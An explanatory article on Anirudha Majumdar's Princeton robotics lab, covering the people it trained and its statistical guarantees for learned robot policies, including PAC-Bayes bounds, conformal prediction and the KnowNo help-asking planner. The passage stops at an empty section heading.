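# Anirudha Majumdar's students, postdocs and influence on safe robot learning

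## What is Majumdar's lab, and what does it try to guarantee about robots?

Anirudha Majumdar runs the Intelligent Robot Motion Lab at Princeton University. The lab studies robots that learn their behaviour from data, and it tries to prove statements about how often such robots will fail. Majumdar took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016, spent a postdoctoral year at Stanford, and is now an associate professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering. He has also worked part-time at Google since at least October 2021, when the notice for his talk *Safety and Generalization Guarantees for Learning-Based Control of Robots* (2021) listed him as a visiting researcher at the company's AI lab in Princeton. By April 2026 he held a 20% post as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Robotics Safety & Alignment team, according to the biography for his talk *Robots That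 Learn To Model The World By Playing* (2026). By then Princeton had also made him and fellow roboticist Aimy Wissa the first co-directors of Princeton Robotics, a campus-wide research initiative. The university announced the appointment in Princeton Engineering's *Majumdar and Wissa are leading growth in ‘humanity-driven robotics’*.

Suppose a drone has flown safely through a thousand obstacle courses, or a robot arm has picked up a million different objects. How likely is it to succeed on a new one? *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) opened with this question, and Majumdar was still opening talks with it years later. A good record is not enough to answer it, because a policy (the rule, often a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions) can overfit, which means it fits the peculiarities of its training cases and does worse on others. Robots are especially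 prone to this because their datasets are usually small.

Control engineers already had ways to guarantee a robot's performance, but these require much knowledge about the world in advance. Robust control starts from an explicit description of the uncertainty, and nobody can write down a probability distribution over all the rooms a robot might enter. Other methods assume that the robot can always fall back on an emergency manoeuvre, such as stopping or flying in a circle, which tends to make it extremely cautious. Still others assume wide gaps between obstacles, which are rare in real places.

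The lab works from examples of environments rather than a description of them. It uses generalization theory, the part of machine learning theory that studies how performance on training data carries over to new data. The National Science Foundation funded this work through a CAREER grant running from August 2021 to July 2026, according to Princeton University. By October 2023, the abstract for Majumdar's talk *Robots that know when they don't know* also included conformal prediction, which turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

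### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit, holding with high probability, on how badly a learned policy will do on average in new environments like the training ones. An environment here can be a field of obstacles, a gust of wind or the object on the table. Running a policy in an environment produces a cost between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 if the robot crashes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average cost is the failure rate.

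The method works with a probability distribution over policies rather than a single policy, and the robot draws its policy at random from that distribution. Before looking at any training environment, the designer fixes a starting distribution, P₀, called the prior. It can hold a sensible guess (for grasping, the lab's prior favoured grips near the object's centre of mass), but the bound stays valid if the guess is poor. Training then produces a new distribution, P. The bound reads:

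expected cost ≤ training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

The expected cost is the average cost of P over new environments, which researchers want to know but cannot observe. The training cost is its average cost over the N training environments. KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved P away from P₀ and is zero when the two are the same. ln is the natural logarithm. δ is the accepted risk that the N training environments were an unlucky sample and the inequality is false, so the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

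With N = 1,000 training environments, a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.01, ln(2√N/δ) is about 8.75. Adding the divergence gives 18.75, and dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.097. If the robot failed in 5% of its training environments, its average failure rate in new ones is at most about 14.7%, with 99% confidence.

Settling on one policy out of roughly 22,000 that the prior treated as equally likely gives a divergence of 10. A divergence of 100, which means a policy tailored much more closely to the training data, raises the limit to 28%. With a divergence of 10 but 10,000 environments, the limit falls to about 8%. Training therefore minimises the whole right-hand side, not just the training cost, and the square-root term penalises overfitting. The lab calculates the figure it finally reports using a tighter version of the same theorem, which has to be solved numerically. In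 this example, the tighter version lowers the limit from 14.7% to about 10.4%.

Majumdar and colleagues showed that policy learning has the same form as ordinary supervised learning if one treats the environment as the input, the robot's resulting trajectory as the output and the cost as the error. The existing theorem for supervised learning therefore applies directly. It places no restriction on the robot's dynamics or sensors, but the designer must be able to compute the cost of any policy in every training environment, which usually requires a simulator.

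One test compared these limits with the real failure rate. A simulated ground vehicle used a depth sensor to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders, with 50 candidate policies and δ = 0.01. The researchers estimated the real failure rate from runs in 100,000 further environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed failure rate (at most) | Estimated real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
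| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

With 100 environments the limit is about twice the real rate, and with 10,000 it is close to the real rate. The robot's policy hardly improved down the table, so nearly all the extra data served to tighten the limit.

The gap was wider for a neural network that chose grasps for a robot arm. After training on 2,000 simulated objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the penalty had a success rate of 78.0%, so the penalty seems to have improved performance as well as making a guarantee possible.

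The lab also tested a real drone, a 75-gram Parrot Swing. Its guaranteed success rate after 1,000 simulated environments was 88.6%, and it completed 18 of 20 flights. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. Strictly, the 88.6% applies to environments like the simulated ones, and applying it to a real room depends on the simulator being accurate.

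### Conformal prediction

A PAC-Bayes bound comes out of the training process, which is awkward for a large language model because someone else has usually trained it already. Conformal prediction needs no retraining and makes no assumptions about the underlying model. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recounts.

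The lab's best-known use of it is KnowNo, a 2023 method by which a robot run by a language model decides when to ask a person for help. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model lists possible next steps and attaches a confidence to each. Conformal prediction then decides which of them to take seriously:

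1. Collect N past cases with known right answers. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score: 1 minus the confidence that the model placed in the right answer. A high score means that the model doubted the truth.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate, ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new case, keep every answer whose confidence is at least 1 minus that score. The answers that remain form the prediction set.

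If one answer remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

With N = 19 and ε = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.70, an answer needs a confidence of at least 0.30 to stay. If the model gives "plastic bowl" 0.50 and "metal bowl" 0.35, both stay and the robot asks which one the person meant. If the user tolerates more mistakes, with ε = 0.2, the position drops to 16. If the 16th score is 0.60, an answer needs at least 0.40, so with the same confidences only the plastic bowl stays and the robot goes ahead without asking.

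The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 possible positions among them. It has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of landing in one of the lowest 18, and whenever it does, the prediction set contains the right answer. Coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer, is therefore at least 90% even if the model's confidences are badly off. A poor model produces larger sets, which lead to more questions. A small calibration set can also make the prediction sets larger. With 19 cases and ε below 0.05, the formula requires a 20th score that does not exist, so the only safe choice is to keep every answer.

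That 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. Someone who deploys a robot normally calibrates it once, and the coverage from that one calibration set may be above or below 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, for continuous scores, coverage given one calibration set follows a Beta distribution. In the example with 19 cases and ε = 0.1, about one calibration set in ten gives coverage below 81%, and about one in a hundred gives coverage below 70%.

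Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, dealt with this by adding a second parameter. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage for new cases is at least 1 − ε. This guarantee has the same two-layered form as the PAC-Bayes bound. Ren and colleagues use this version with 400 calibration cases and δ = 0.01, and they calibrate to a stricter error rate than the one they promise. By the Beta formula, guaranteeing 85% coverage means calibrating for errors of about 11% instead of 15%, so the robot asks for help somewhat more often.

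### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, independently of each other. They can therefore hold in a kitchen the robot has never entered, if that kind of kitchen could have turned up in the sample, but they don't cover a robot calibrated in offices and then used in family homes. A difference between the conditions a robot was trained or calibrated in and those it meets in use is called distribution shift, and the standard form of either guarantee no longer holds when it occurs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) attaches the same condition to a conformal method for detecting robot failures. Independence can also fail within a single task, because the robot's first action changes the situation it faces next. KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole sequences of steps.

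There are partial remedies. Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to environments that differ from the training ones by no more than a stated amount, again measured by KL divergence. They tested it on obstacles whose radius averaged 11 centimetres more than in training. With 5,000 training environments, allowing for this shift raised the guaranteed maximum failure rate from 7.0% to 19.7%, while the actual rate rose only from 5.4% to 8.2%. The extended bound also requires the designer to know in advance how far conditions will drift, which is hard outside a simulator. For conformal prediction, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points to variants that reweight the calibration cases to resemble the new conditions, and to others that adapt as the shift happens.

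Even without a shift, neither guarantee ensures that the robot is safe in a particular case. Suppose nine in ten instructions are clear and the rest are vague, and the prediction set contains the right answer for 95% of the clear ones but only 45% of the vague ones. Coverage is still 90% overall, but it is much lower for a person who habitually gives vague instructions. More calibration data won't fix this in general. Angelopoulos and Bates cite proofs that, for an arbitrary continuous distribution, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case.

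Coverage also counts every miss equally. Fetching the wrong drink and putting the metal bowl in the microwave each count as one error, and a robot with 90% coverage may make either. The PAC-Bayes bound lets the designer weight a dangerous failure more heavily than a harmless one, but it still limits only the average.

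## Who trained in the lab, what did they work on and where did they go?

Five people did much of the lab's work on guarantees and limits after 2020: Sushant Veer, Alec Farid, Vincent Pacelli, Anushri Dixit and Allen Ren. Veer went to NVIDIA, and Dixit went to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Pacelli went to Georgia Tech, and his latest paper directly extends a result from Princeton. Ren shifted from guarantees to improving performance and reportedly joined the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Farid's last documented post is an internship at NVIDIA.

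### Sushant Veer

Veer finished his doctorate at the University of Delaware in 2018 and then was a postdoc in Majumdar's department, according to NVIDIA's *Sushant Veer*. At Princeton he worked with Ren and Majumdar on imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task by copying a person's demonstrations. Copying alone doesn't guarantee that the robot will do the task well, because the demonstrations may be poor or the robot may copy them badly.

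In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020), Ren, Veer and Majumdar used demonstrations to build the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound. Training then starts close to behaviour that already works, which keeps the bound tight.

Training has two stages. In the first, a neural network compresses each demonstration into a short list of numbers (ten for grasping a mug) and learns to reconstruct the person's action from that list and a camera image. Different lists produce different behaviour, such as gripping the mug at different points on its rim, so picking a list at random means picking a policy at random. In the second stage, the network stays fixed and the robot practises in new simulated environments while an optimiser adjusts the distribution of lists to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The simulator provides no gradients, so the optimiser tries random variations and moves towards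 those that perform better.

The demonstrations were cheap, since 300 mug grasps took about an hour to collect. The guarantees in this table hold with 99% confidence.

| Task | Training environments | Success after copying alone | Guaranteed success (at least) | Success in simulation | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 |
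| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 |
| Indoor navigation | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% | not tested |

The second stage provided the guarantee and also improved every policy. The real arm succeeded at the easy box-pushing task 39 out of 45 times (86.7%), about two points below the guaranteed rate. Ren and colleagues suspected imperfect depth images and small differences between the simulated and real arms, but chance could also explain so small a gap.

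Veer is now a senior research scientist in NVIDIA's Autonomous Vehicle Research Group. He develops algorithmic guardrails for AI-powered self-driving cars, according to *Injecting Traffic Rules in AI-Powered Autonomous Vehicles*, CPS-VO's notice for one of his talks. Veer describes his research as covering planning that follows traffic laws and monitors that detect when a learned component is failing.

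The work on traffic laws draws partly on formal logic and offers a different kind of assurance from a PAC-Bayes bound. If a rule has a precise logical form, a computer can check a planned path against it before the car moves. This can rule out a specific violation on a specific drive, which a bound on the average failure rate can't do. But the check is only as reliable as the car's perception of the road, and it doesn't predict how often the car will fail in a new city.

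### Alec Farid

Farid was one of Majumdar's doctoral students and a co-author of *PAC-Bayes Control*. That method provides guarantees only for policies trained in a particular way, so it doesn't help someone who already has a policy and wants to know when it will fail. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) keeps the existing policy unchanged and trains a second network to predict when the policy will fail.

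The second network receives the same images as the robot and predicts at each moment whether the run will end in failure. If it predicts failure, the robot switches to a backup, such as stopping and landing. Each run counts as one case, and the network is wrong if it misses a failure or predicts one during a run that would have succeeded. The PAC-Bayes theorem then bounds the error rate in new environments, just as it bounds a policy's loss.

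The researchers tested this on the Parrot Swing drone, which takes about half a second to stop, so the network had to predict a crash at least that far ahead. In one setting they placed obstacles at random, and the drone's policy crashed in 25.3% of simulated runs. The predictor's guaranteed maximum error rate was 12.8%, and its actual rate in simulation was 10.1%. In the other setting they hid extra obstacles behind the visible ones, and the policy crashed in 51.4% of runs. There the guaranteed maximum was 15.4%, and the actual rate was 12.5%.

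They also flew the real drone 15 times in each setting. The predictor caught all 11 runs that would have ended in a crash and needlessly stopped 3 of the other 19. Catching all 11 is a good result, but with so few crashes to test on, the predictor could still miss as many as a quarter of them in the long run.

A limit on total errors can be misleading when failures are rare. If one flight in ten ends in a crash, a predictor that never raises the alarm is useless but wrong only 10% of the time. Farid and colleagues therefore derived a second bound, which separately limits the share of failures missed and the share of false alarms and lets the designer choose how much weight to give each. The second bound requires more data, because it depends on how many examples of the rarer outcome the training set contains.

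They also considered conformal prediction but preferred PAC-Bayes, because the ordinary conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. A year later, the lab used conformal prediction for KnowNo, whose lead authors included Ren and Dixit. Vovk's version of the guarantee is not limited to an average over calibration sets.

Farid then interned at NVIDIA, where he and Veer built a failure monitor for the trajectory predictor, the part of a self-driving car that forecasts where other road users will go. These forecasts are often wrong, but most of the errors are harmless. The monitor calculates how much an error would affect the car's own plan, so a bad forecast for a car far behind matters less than one for a pedestrian about to step into the road. As in the Princeton paper, the work addresses both missed failures and false alarms. NVIDIA's *Alec Farid* page lists him as an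 intern and doctoral candidate, his last documented position.

### The link with NVIDIA

Two of Majumdar's other students also spent time at NVIDIA. The company's *Allen Ren* describes Ren as a Princeton doctoral student working with Majumdar, and its *Asher Hancock* lists Hancock as an intern in the same vehicle group as Veer.

*PAC-Bayes Generalization Certificates for Learned Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2023), whose authors include Veer, Hancock and Majumdar, also came out of this connection and combines the lab's two main tools. Tuning the model on the calibration cases can make the prediction sets smaller, and so more useful. But the tuned model then does unusually well on those cases, so they no longer represent new ones and the guarantee fails. The usual remedy is to set aside some of the data for calibration. The 2023 method instead uses a PAC-Bayes bound to account for the tuning,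 so all the data can be used for both tuning and calibration. This matters most when there is little data.

People and methods have clearly moved between Princeton and NVIDIA's researchers. The papers and internships don't show whether any of this has reached the software in NVIDIA's commercial driving systems.

### Vincent Pacelli

The guarantees in Veer's and Farid's papers put a limit on how badly a robot will do. Pacelli worked on the opposite limit, the best that any robot could do with a given sensor. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) was motivated by the dispute between Tesla, which favours cameras alone for self-driving cars, and Waymo, which uses many kinds of sensor. If cameras alone can't achieve a low enough collision rate, better software can't solve the problem.

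For a single decision, the limit depends on two numbers. One is q, the best success rate the robot could achieve without looking at all. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor reading and the true state of the world, which measures how much a reading reveals. The highest possible success rate is the largest p that satisfies:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between succeeding with probability p and succeeding with probability q. If a robot would succeed half the time without its sensor, and the sensor provides 0.1 units of information (the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69), the formula limits its success rate to about 72%. The same sensor may be too poor for that task but good enough for an easier one, where the robot already succeeds 90% of the time without it and the limit is about 99.9%.

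For tasks with several steps, the method applies the limit to the last step and works backwards. One test was a small textbook problem in which a robot has to reach a goal without falling into lava. The robot can reach the goal from any starting point without sensing anything by going left, right and right again, which earns an average reward of 3.425. The calculated limit for a sensor that gave no information was 3.5, only slightly higher.

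In another test, a robot tried to stay under a falling ball. An ordinary controller with a perfect sensor scored higher than the calculated limit for a noisy sensor, which proves that the noisy sensor is worse for this task no matter what software uses it. These problems are much simpler than driving a car in traffic, though, and the method needs an accurate model of the sensor's noise and a finite list of possible actions.

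Pacelli has kept working on this problem since leaving Princeton. He took his master's degree at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017, and the alumni page *Vincent Pacelli*, from the university's GRASP Lab, lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at Georgia Tech. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, which also gives Georgia Tech as his affiliation, Pacelli and Theodorou (2026) identify a weakness in the Princeton method and repair it.

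The Princeton method calculates a sensor's information as if the robot were acting blindly. A car steered blindly could end up almost anywhere, so a reading of its position seems to reveal a lot. But a car that steers well stays close to its target, so its readings vary much less and reveal less. The method therefore overestimates the sensor's information and makes the limit too loose, especially where feedback helps most.

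The new method considers J, the average cost of the best possible controller. The lower J is, the less the robot can stray and the less information its sensor can provide. This limit on information implies a minimum cost, Φ(J), so J must be at least Φ(J). Because Φ(J) falls as J rises, the two are equal at exactly one value, and the best possible cost cannot be lower than that. A computer can find this value by repeatedly halving an interval.

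On a simple problem with a known best cost, the new limit reached more than 80% of that cost at moderate sensor noise. On a simulated car following a target, the new limit was useful at every noise level, while a limit calculated from the uncontrolled car was not useful at any. The method also no longer requires a finite list of actions. Among the five researchers, the link between doctoral and current work is most direct for Pacelli.

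### Anushri Dixit

Dixit was a postdoc at Princeton from March 2023 to May 2024 and became an assistant professor at UCLA in July 2024, according to her CV. Her main paper with Majumdar, *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), deals with robots that rely on a vision model trained by someone else. The model draws three-dimensional boxes around obstacles. If a box is too small, the robot may drive into the part that sticks out.

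Enlarging all future boxes to make up for shortfalls measured in test rooms makes the robot take different routes. It then sees the furniture from new angles, a distribution shift caused by the correction itself, and the measurements no longer apply.

Dixit and colleagues avoided it by measuring the worst case over the whole room:

1. Collect about 400 rooms in which the true positions of the obstacles are known.
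2. In each room, run the vision model from many viewpoints and find the smallest enlargement that would make the boxes cover every obstacle from every viewpoint. That is the room's score.
3. Use conformal prediction to choose an enlargement that will be sufficient in a new room with the desired probability.

If the tolerated failure rate is 15%, for example, the robot uses roughly the 357th smallest of the 400 scores. Because the score covers every viewpoint, it doesn't matter which route the robot takes. In practice, the researchers checked a fixed sample of viewpoints because checking all of them is impossible. The robot's planner can use the same sample.

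Planning for the worst case could make the robot so cautious that it never moves. The method reduces this problem by combining views. If the enlarged box from each viewpoint contains the whole obstacle, then so does the overlap of the boxes. The robot treats only this overlap as occupied, and the overlap shrinks as the robot moves around.

The researchers tested the method in 100 simulated rooms and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs. In simulation, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the chosen limit at every setting. A version of conformal prediction that averaged over viewpoints exceeded its limit at every setting, which suggests that the self-inflicted shift is a real problem. The method improved safety by up to 40% over the alternatives, and the robot completed only slightly fewer tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover moving obstacles, such as people.

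Anushri Dixit of UCLA lists safety-critical decision-making and risk-aware planning among her interests. Much of her recent work concerns tail risk, the average over the worst few per cent of cases. This addresses a weakness of the Princeton guarantees, which limit only the overall average. In a 2025 paper, she and a student co-author, Y. Zeng, apply risk-aware learning to walking robots.

Dixit brought some of this expertise to Majumdar's lab. Her doctoral thesis at Caltech was about risk-aware planning, and a paper she co-wrote on conformal prediction for robots among moving agents came out in December 2022, before she arrived at Princeton.

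### Allen Ren

Ren worked with Majumdar from at least 2020 and was lead author on both the imitation learning paper and KnowNo. He also worked with Jaime Fisac's group at Princeton. His publication list shifts gradually from papers mostly about guarantees to papers more about language models and improving the performance of large policies.

The clearest example is *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO, 2024), which Ren wrote with Majumdar and seven others. A diffusion policy is a network that produces a robot's action by refining random noise over several steps. Such policies copy demonstrations well, but the demonstrations are often few or flawed. Reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error, could make up for that.

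Policy gradient, the standard method, makes actions more likely if they led to a high reward. This requires the probability that the policy would choose each action, which is hard to calculate for a diffusion policy because many different paths through the noise can end in the same action. The probability of each refinement step, however, follows a simple formula, so DPPO treats every step as a separate decision within the robot's larger sequence of decisions. Researchers had expected policy gradient to work poorly on diffusion policies, but the results contradicted this.

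With this solution, if a task takes 100 actions and each action takes 10 refinement steps, the learning algorithm has to deal with 1,000 decisions instead of 100. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) called DPPO the most effective approach then available but found that it needed too many trials. The newer method draws all the random noise in advance, so refinement becomes a fixed calculation and only the final action counts as a decision.

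DPPO, like Ren's 2020 paper with Veer, trains a robot first to copy a person and then to improve through practice. The second stage minimised an upper limit on the failure rate in the 2020 paper, but in DPPO it maximises the reward and provides no guarantee.

Ren's reported move to Physical Intelligence in 2025 would fit this change. The company says it wants to build a model that can control any robot to do any task, and in March 2026 it released a method for improving its models quickly through reinforcement learning. The most recent position documented for Ren on a first-hand page is doctoral student at Princeton.

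### David Snyder and the current students

David Snyder, co-first author of the failure prediction paper with Farid, then studied how to tell whether one robot policy is better than another. If one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, a standard statistical test needs about 200 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lab's tests on real robots used 15 to 75 trials per setting.

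Snyder worked on sequential tests, which let researchers check results during an experiment and stop early when the difference between two policies is large. Robot trials are slow, so researchers are tempted to stop early with ordinary tests too, which produces false findings. A test designed to be wrong 5% of the time when two policies are equally good will be wrong about 19% of the time if researchers check it at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first positive result. Sequential tests use stricter thresholds at these checks to keep the overall error rate at the intended level. Like the PAC-Bayes bound, they let researchers assess reliability from a limited number of trials, but they apply to any policy, however it was trained.

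That flexibility matters more now that the lab works with very large models. Hancock studies vision-language-action models, single networks that take images and an instruction and output robot movements, and world models, which predict what will happen if the robot takes a certain action. He aims to make both more reliable in conditions unlike their training data, where the standard guarantees don't apply. In 2024 he, Ren and Majumdar wrote a paper on making vision-language-action models less sensitive to visual changes by altering the images they receive while the robot is running. The method needs no retraining, so it suits models that a company has already built. Majumdar also addressed world models in an April 2026 talk on robots that learn to model the world by playing.

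## How does KnowNo decide when to ask for help, and who has built on it?

Conformal prediction needs a list of possible answers and a confidence for each. An LLM planner, a large language model that turns an instruction into steps for a robot, writes free text, so KnowNo converts each planning decision into a multiple-choice question. Ren and colleagues also extended the guarantee to plans of several steps and gave an oral presentation on the work at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning.

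### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

1. The model receives a written description of the scene, the person's instruction and a few worked examples. It writes four different candidates for the next step.
2. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
3. The model has to pick the correct option by answering with a single letter. The probability it assigns to each letter is its confidence in that option.
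4. Conformal prediction narrows the list in the usual way. If the robot has to ask, the person chooses from the options that remain, and a person who chooses "not listed" supplies the right step.

A simpler measure of confidence would be the probability of the whole sentence, but longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities regardless of quality. In a simulated task with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", a robot using sentence probabilities asked for help every time, while one using answer letters asked in 79% of cases.

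For plans of several steps, KnowNo scores a sequence by its least confident step. If the model gives the three right steps of a task confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the sequence scores 0.6. Calibrating on whole sequences produces one threshold for the entire task. If the lowest confidence is above the threshold, the others are too, so the robot can apply the threshold at each step without knowing what comes later. The guaranteed success rate covers the whole task. A separate 90% guarantee for each step would be much weaker, since three independent steps would all succeed only 73% of the time.

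At each point in a calibration sequence, every earlier step is correct. As long as each prediction set contains the correct step, the robot either takes that step or gets it from the person, so it stays within the conditions covered by calibration.

### How well it worked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a chosen level. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted Simple Set until it produced correct plans as often as KnowNo.

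| Test on real robots | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | KnowNo's help rate | Simple Set's help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 72% of steps |
| Fetching and putting away objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 81% |
| Moving objects with two arms | 85% | 84% | 9 of 10 | 92% | not compared |

The plans came close to their targets in all three tests. Without help, only 41% of the sorting plans and 62% of the kitchen plans were correct. Across all experiments, including simulated ones, KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the baselines.

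In the sorting test, the robot using KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of tasks, even though the guaranteed success rate was only 75%. But the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a home robot might ask less often.

KnowNo's guarantee held with GPT-3.5, a poorer language model that was biased towards the letters D and E. KnowNo still produced correct plans in 87% of the kitchen cases, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

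### What the guarantee requires

Besides the usual condition that new cases resemble the calibration cases, KnowNo's guarantee depends on four things:

- **Correct answers from people.** Someone who picks the metal bowl by mistake can cause a failure that the guarantee doesn't count.
- **An accurate description of the scene.** The object detector confused some of the toy foods, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting them in the same scene.
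- **Reliable execution.** In the kitchen, the robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time. Multiplying this by the 87% of correct plans gives about 75%, which explains why it completed only 76% of tasks.
- **Access to the model's probabilities.** A company that sells access to a language model may not reveal the probability of each answer letter.

Even when all four hold, the robot may not ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen case, a person asked it to put "the soda" in the drawer. There were two sodas and two drawers, but KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to a bias in the model towards the top drawer.

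### Reducing unnecessary questions

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo in *Introspective Planning*, using 200 household instructions, many of them involving safety. KnowNo's prediction sets contained the intended action 84.5% of the time, against a target of 85%. But it asked for help on 51.3% of the instructions that had only one reasonable meaning, and when it acted without asking, it was wrong 35.3% of the time.

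The last figure is consistent with the guarantee, which averages over all cases, including the many in which a person chose the action. KnowNo acted alone in only 22.5% of cases, so its confident mistakes made up about 8% of the total. Anyone who reads "85% success" as the reliability of the robot's own decisions would greatly overestimate it.

Their solution is to have the model reason about ambiguity before it answers. For each of 400 training instructions, a person marks the acceptable options and the model writes an explanation of why they are acceptable. Given a new instruction, the model sees the explanations for the three most similar training instructions. Conformal prediction is then applied as before. The rate of needless questions fell to 6.4%, and the share of wrong actions when the robot acted alone fell to 21.6%. The method requires extra labelling, although about 100 examples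 gave satisfactory results.

The best results came without conformal prediction. When the model used the same explanations but directly stated which options were valid, the success rate was 96.5%. It asked no needless questions and was wrong in 3.8% of the cases where it acted alone. This version has no guarantee, and a similar approach did badly in the KnowNo experiments. There, an older model that was asked to list the plausible options reached only 35% success on vague directions such as "next to". Language models have improved greatly since both papers, so the main reason to use a conformal threshold today may be the guarantee rather than fewer questions.

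Another approach is to train the language model itself. Ren and colleagues had tried to fine-tune GPT-3 for their simpler baselines, but it overfitted. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) succeeded with a small model, Gemma3-1B, by building the conformal threshold into training. Their training objective adds a penalty when the prediction set contains both the right action and another action. If the threshold is 0.30, the right action scores 0.50 and another scores 0.35, the penalty is based on the 0.05 by which the other action exceeds the threshold. Once training pushes that action below 0.30, the robot no longer needs to ask. The penalty does not apply when the right action is missing, so the model learns to include the right action before it learns to narrow the set. The threshold changes as the model does, so the training procedure recalculates it periodically.

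They tested this in a simulated grid world with six possible actions and a 95% target. The untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the help rate to 12.7%, and the new penalty reduced it further to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without any questions from 41.2% to 49.8%. At run time, the robot uses the same conformal procedure as KnowNo.

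### Longer missions and teams of robots

A long mission gives the language model more chances to be unsure. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) presents HERACLEs, a system that divides the mission into smaller tasks. The user describes the tasks in ordinary language and their order in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "deliver the pen only after the apple or the drink". A conventional planner picks the next task, and the language model works out the steps. If the model is unsure how to deliver the drink, the robot first asks the planner for another task, such as delivering the apple. It asks a person only if there is no suitable alternative.

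KnowNo is harder to apply to teams of robots. If each robot has 28 possible actions, two robots have 784 combinations and fifteen have more than 10²¹, which is too many for a language model to score. KnowNo asks the model for a shortlist, but this works less well as the team grows. With three robots, a shortlist of four contained a valid option at only 48% of steps. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) describes S-ATLAS, a planner in which robots choose actions one after another. Each robot takes the earlier choices into account and has its own prediction set, so a person can see which robot needs help. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, 94.6% of the plans were correct.

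This table compares the help rates of these systems with KnowNo's.

| System | Language model | Target | Help rate | KnowNo's help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspective planning (Liang and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 85% | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| HERACLEs (Wang and colleagues) | Llama 2-13B | 90% | 9% | 81% |
| HERACLEs | Llama 3-8B | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| S-ATLAS, two robots (Wang and colleagues) | Llama 2-7B | 90% | 29% | 88% |
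| S-ATLAS, two robots | Llama 3-8B | 90% | 8% | 30% |

The largest gap, between 9% and 81%, comes partly from the inputs, not just from better handling of uncertainty. HERACLEs receives a mission that the user has already divided into tasks, while KnowNo receives the whole mission as one instruction. People who can't write temporal logic wouldn't get this benefit.

For its comparison, S-ATLAS adapts KnowNo to treat the team as one robot. Each decision then covers both robots, which may explain part of the difference. If two robots each ask independently in 29% of their decisions, at least one asks about half the time, which is still far below 88%.

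### Different risks and missing information

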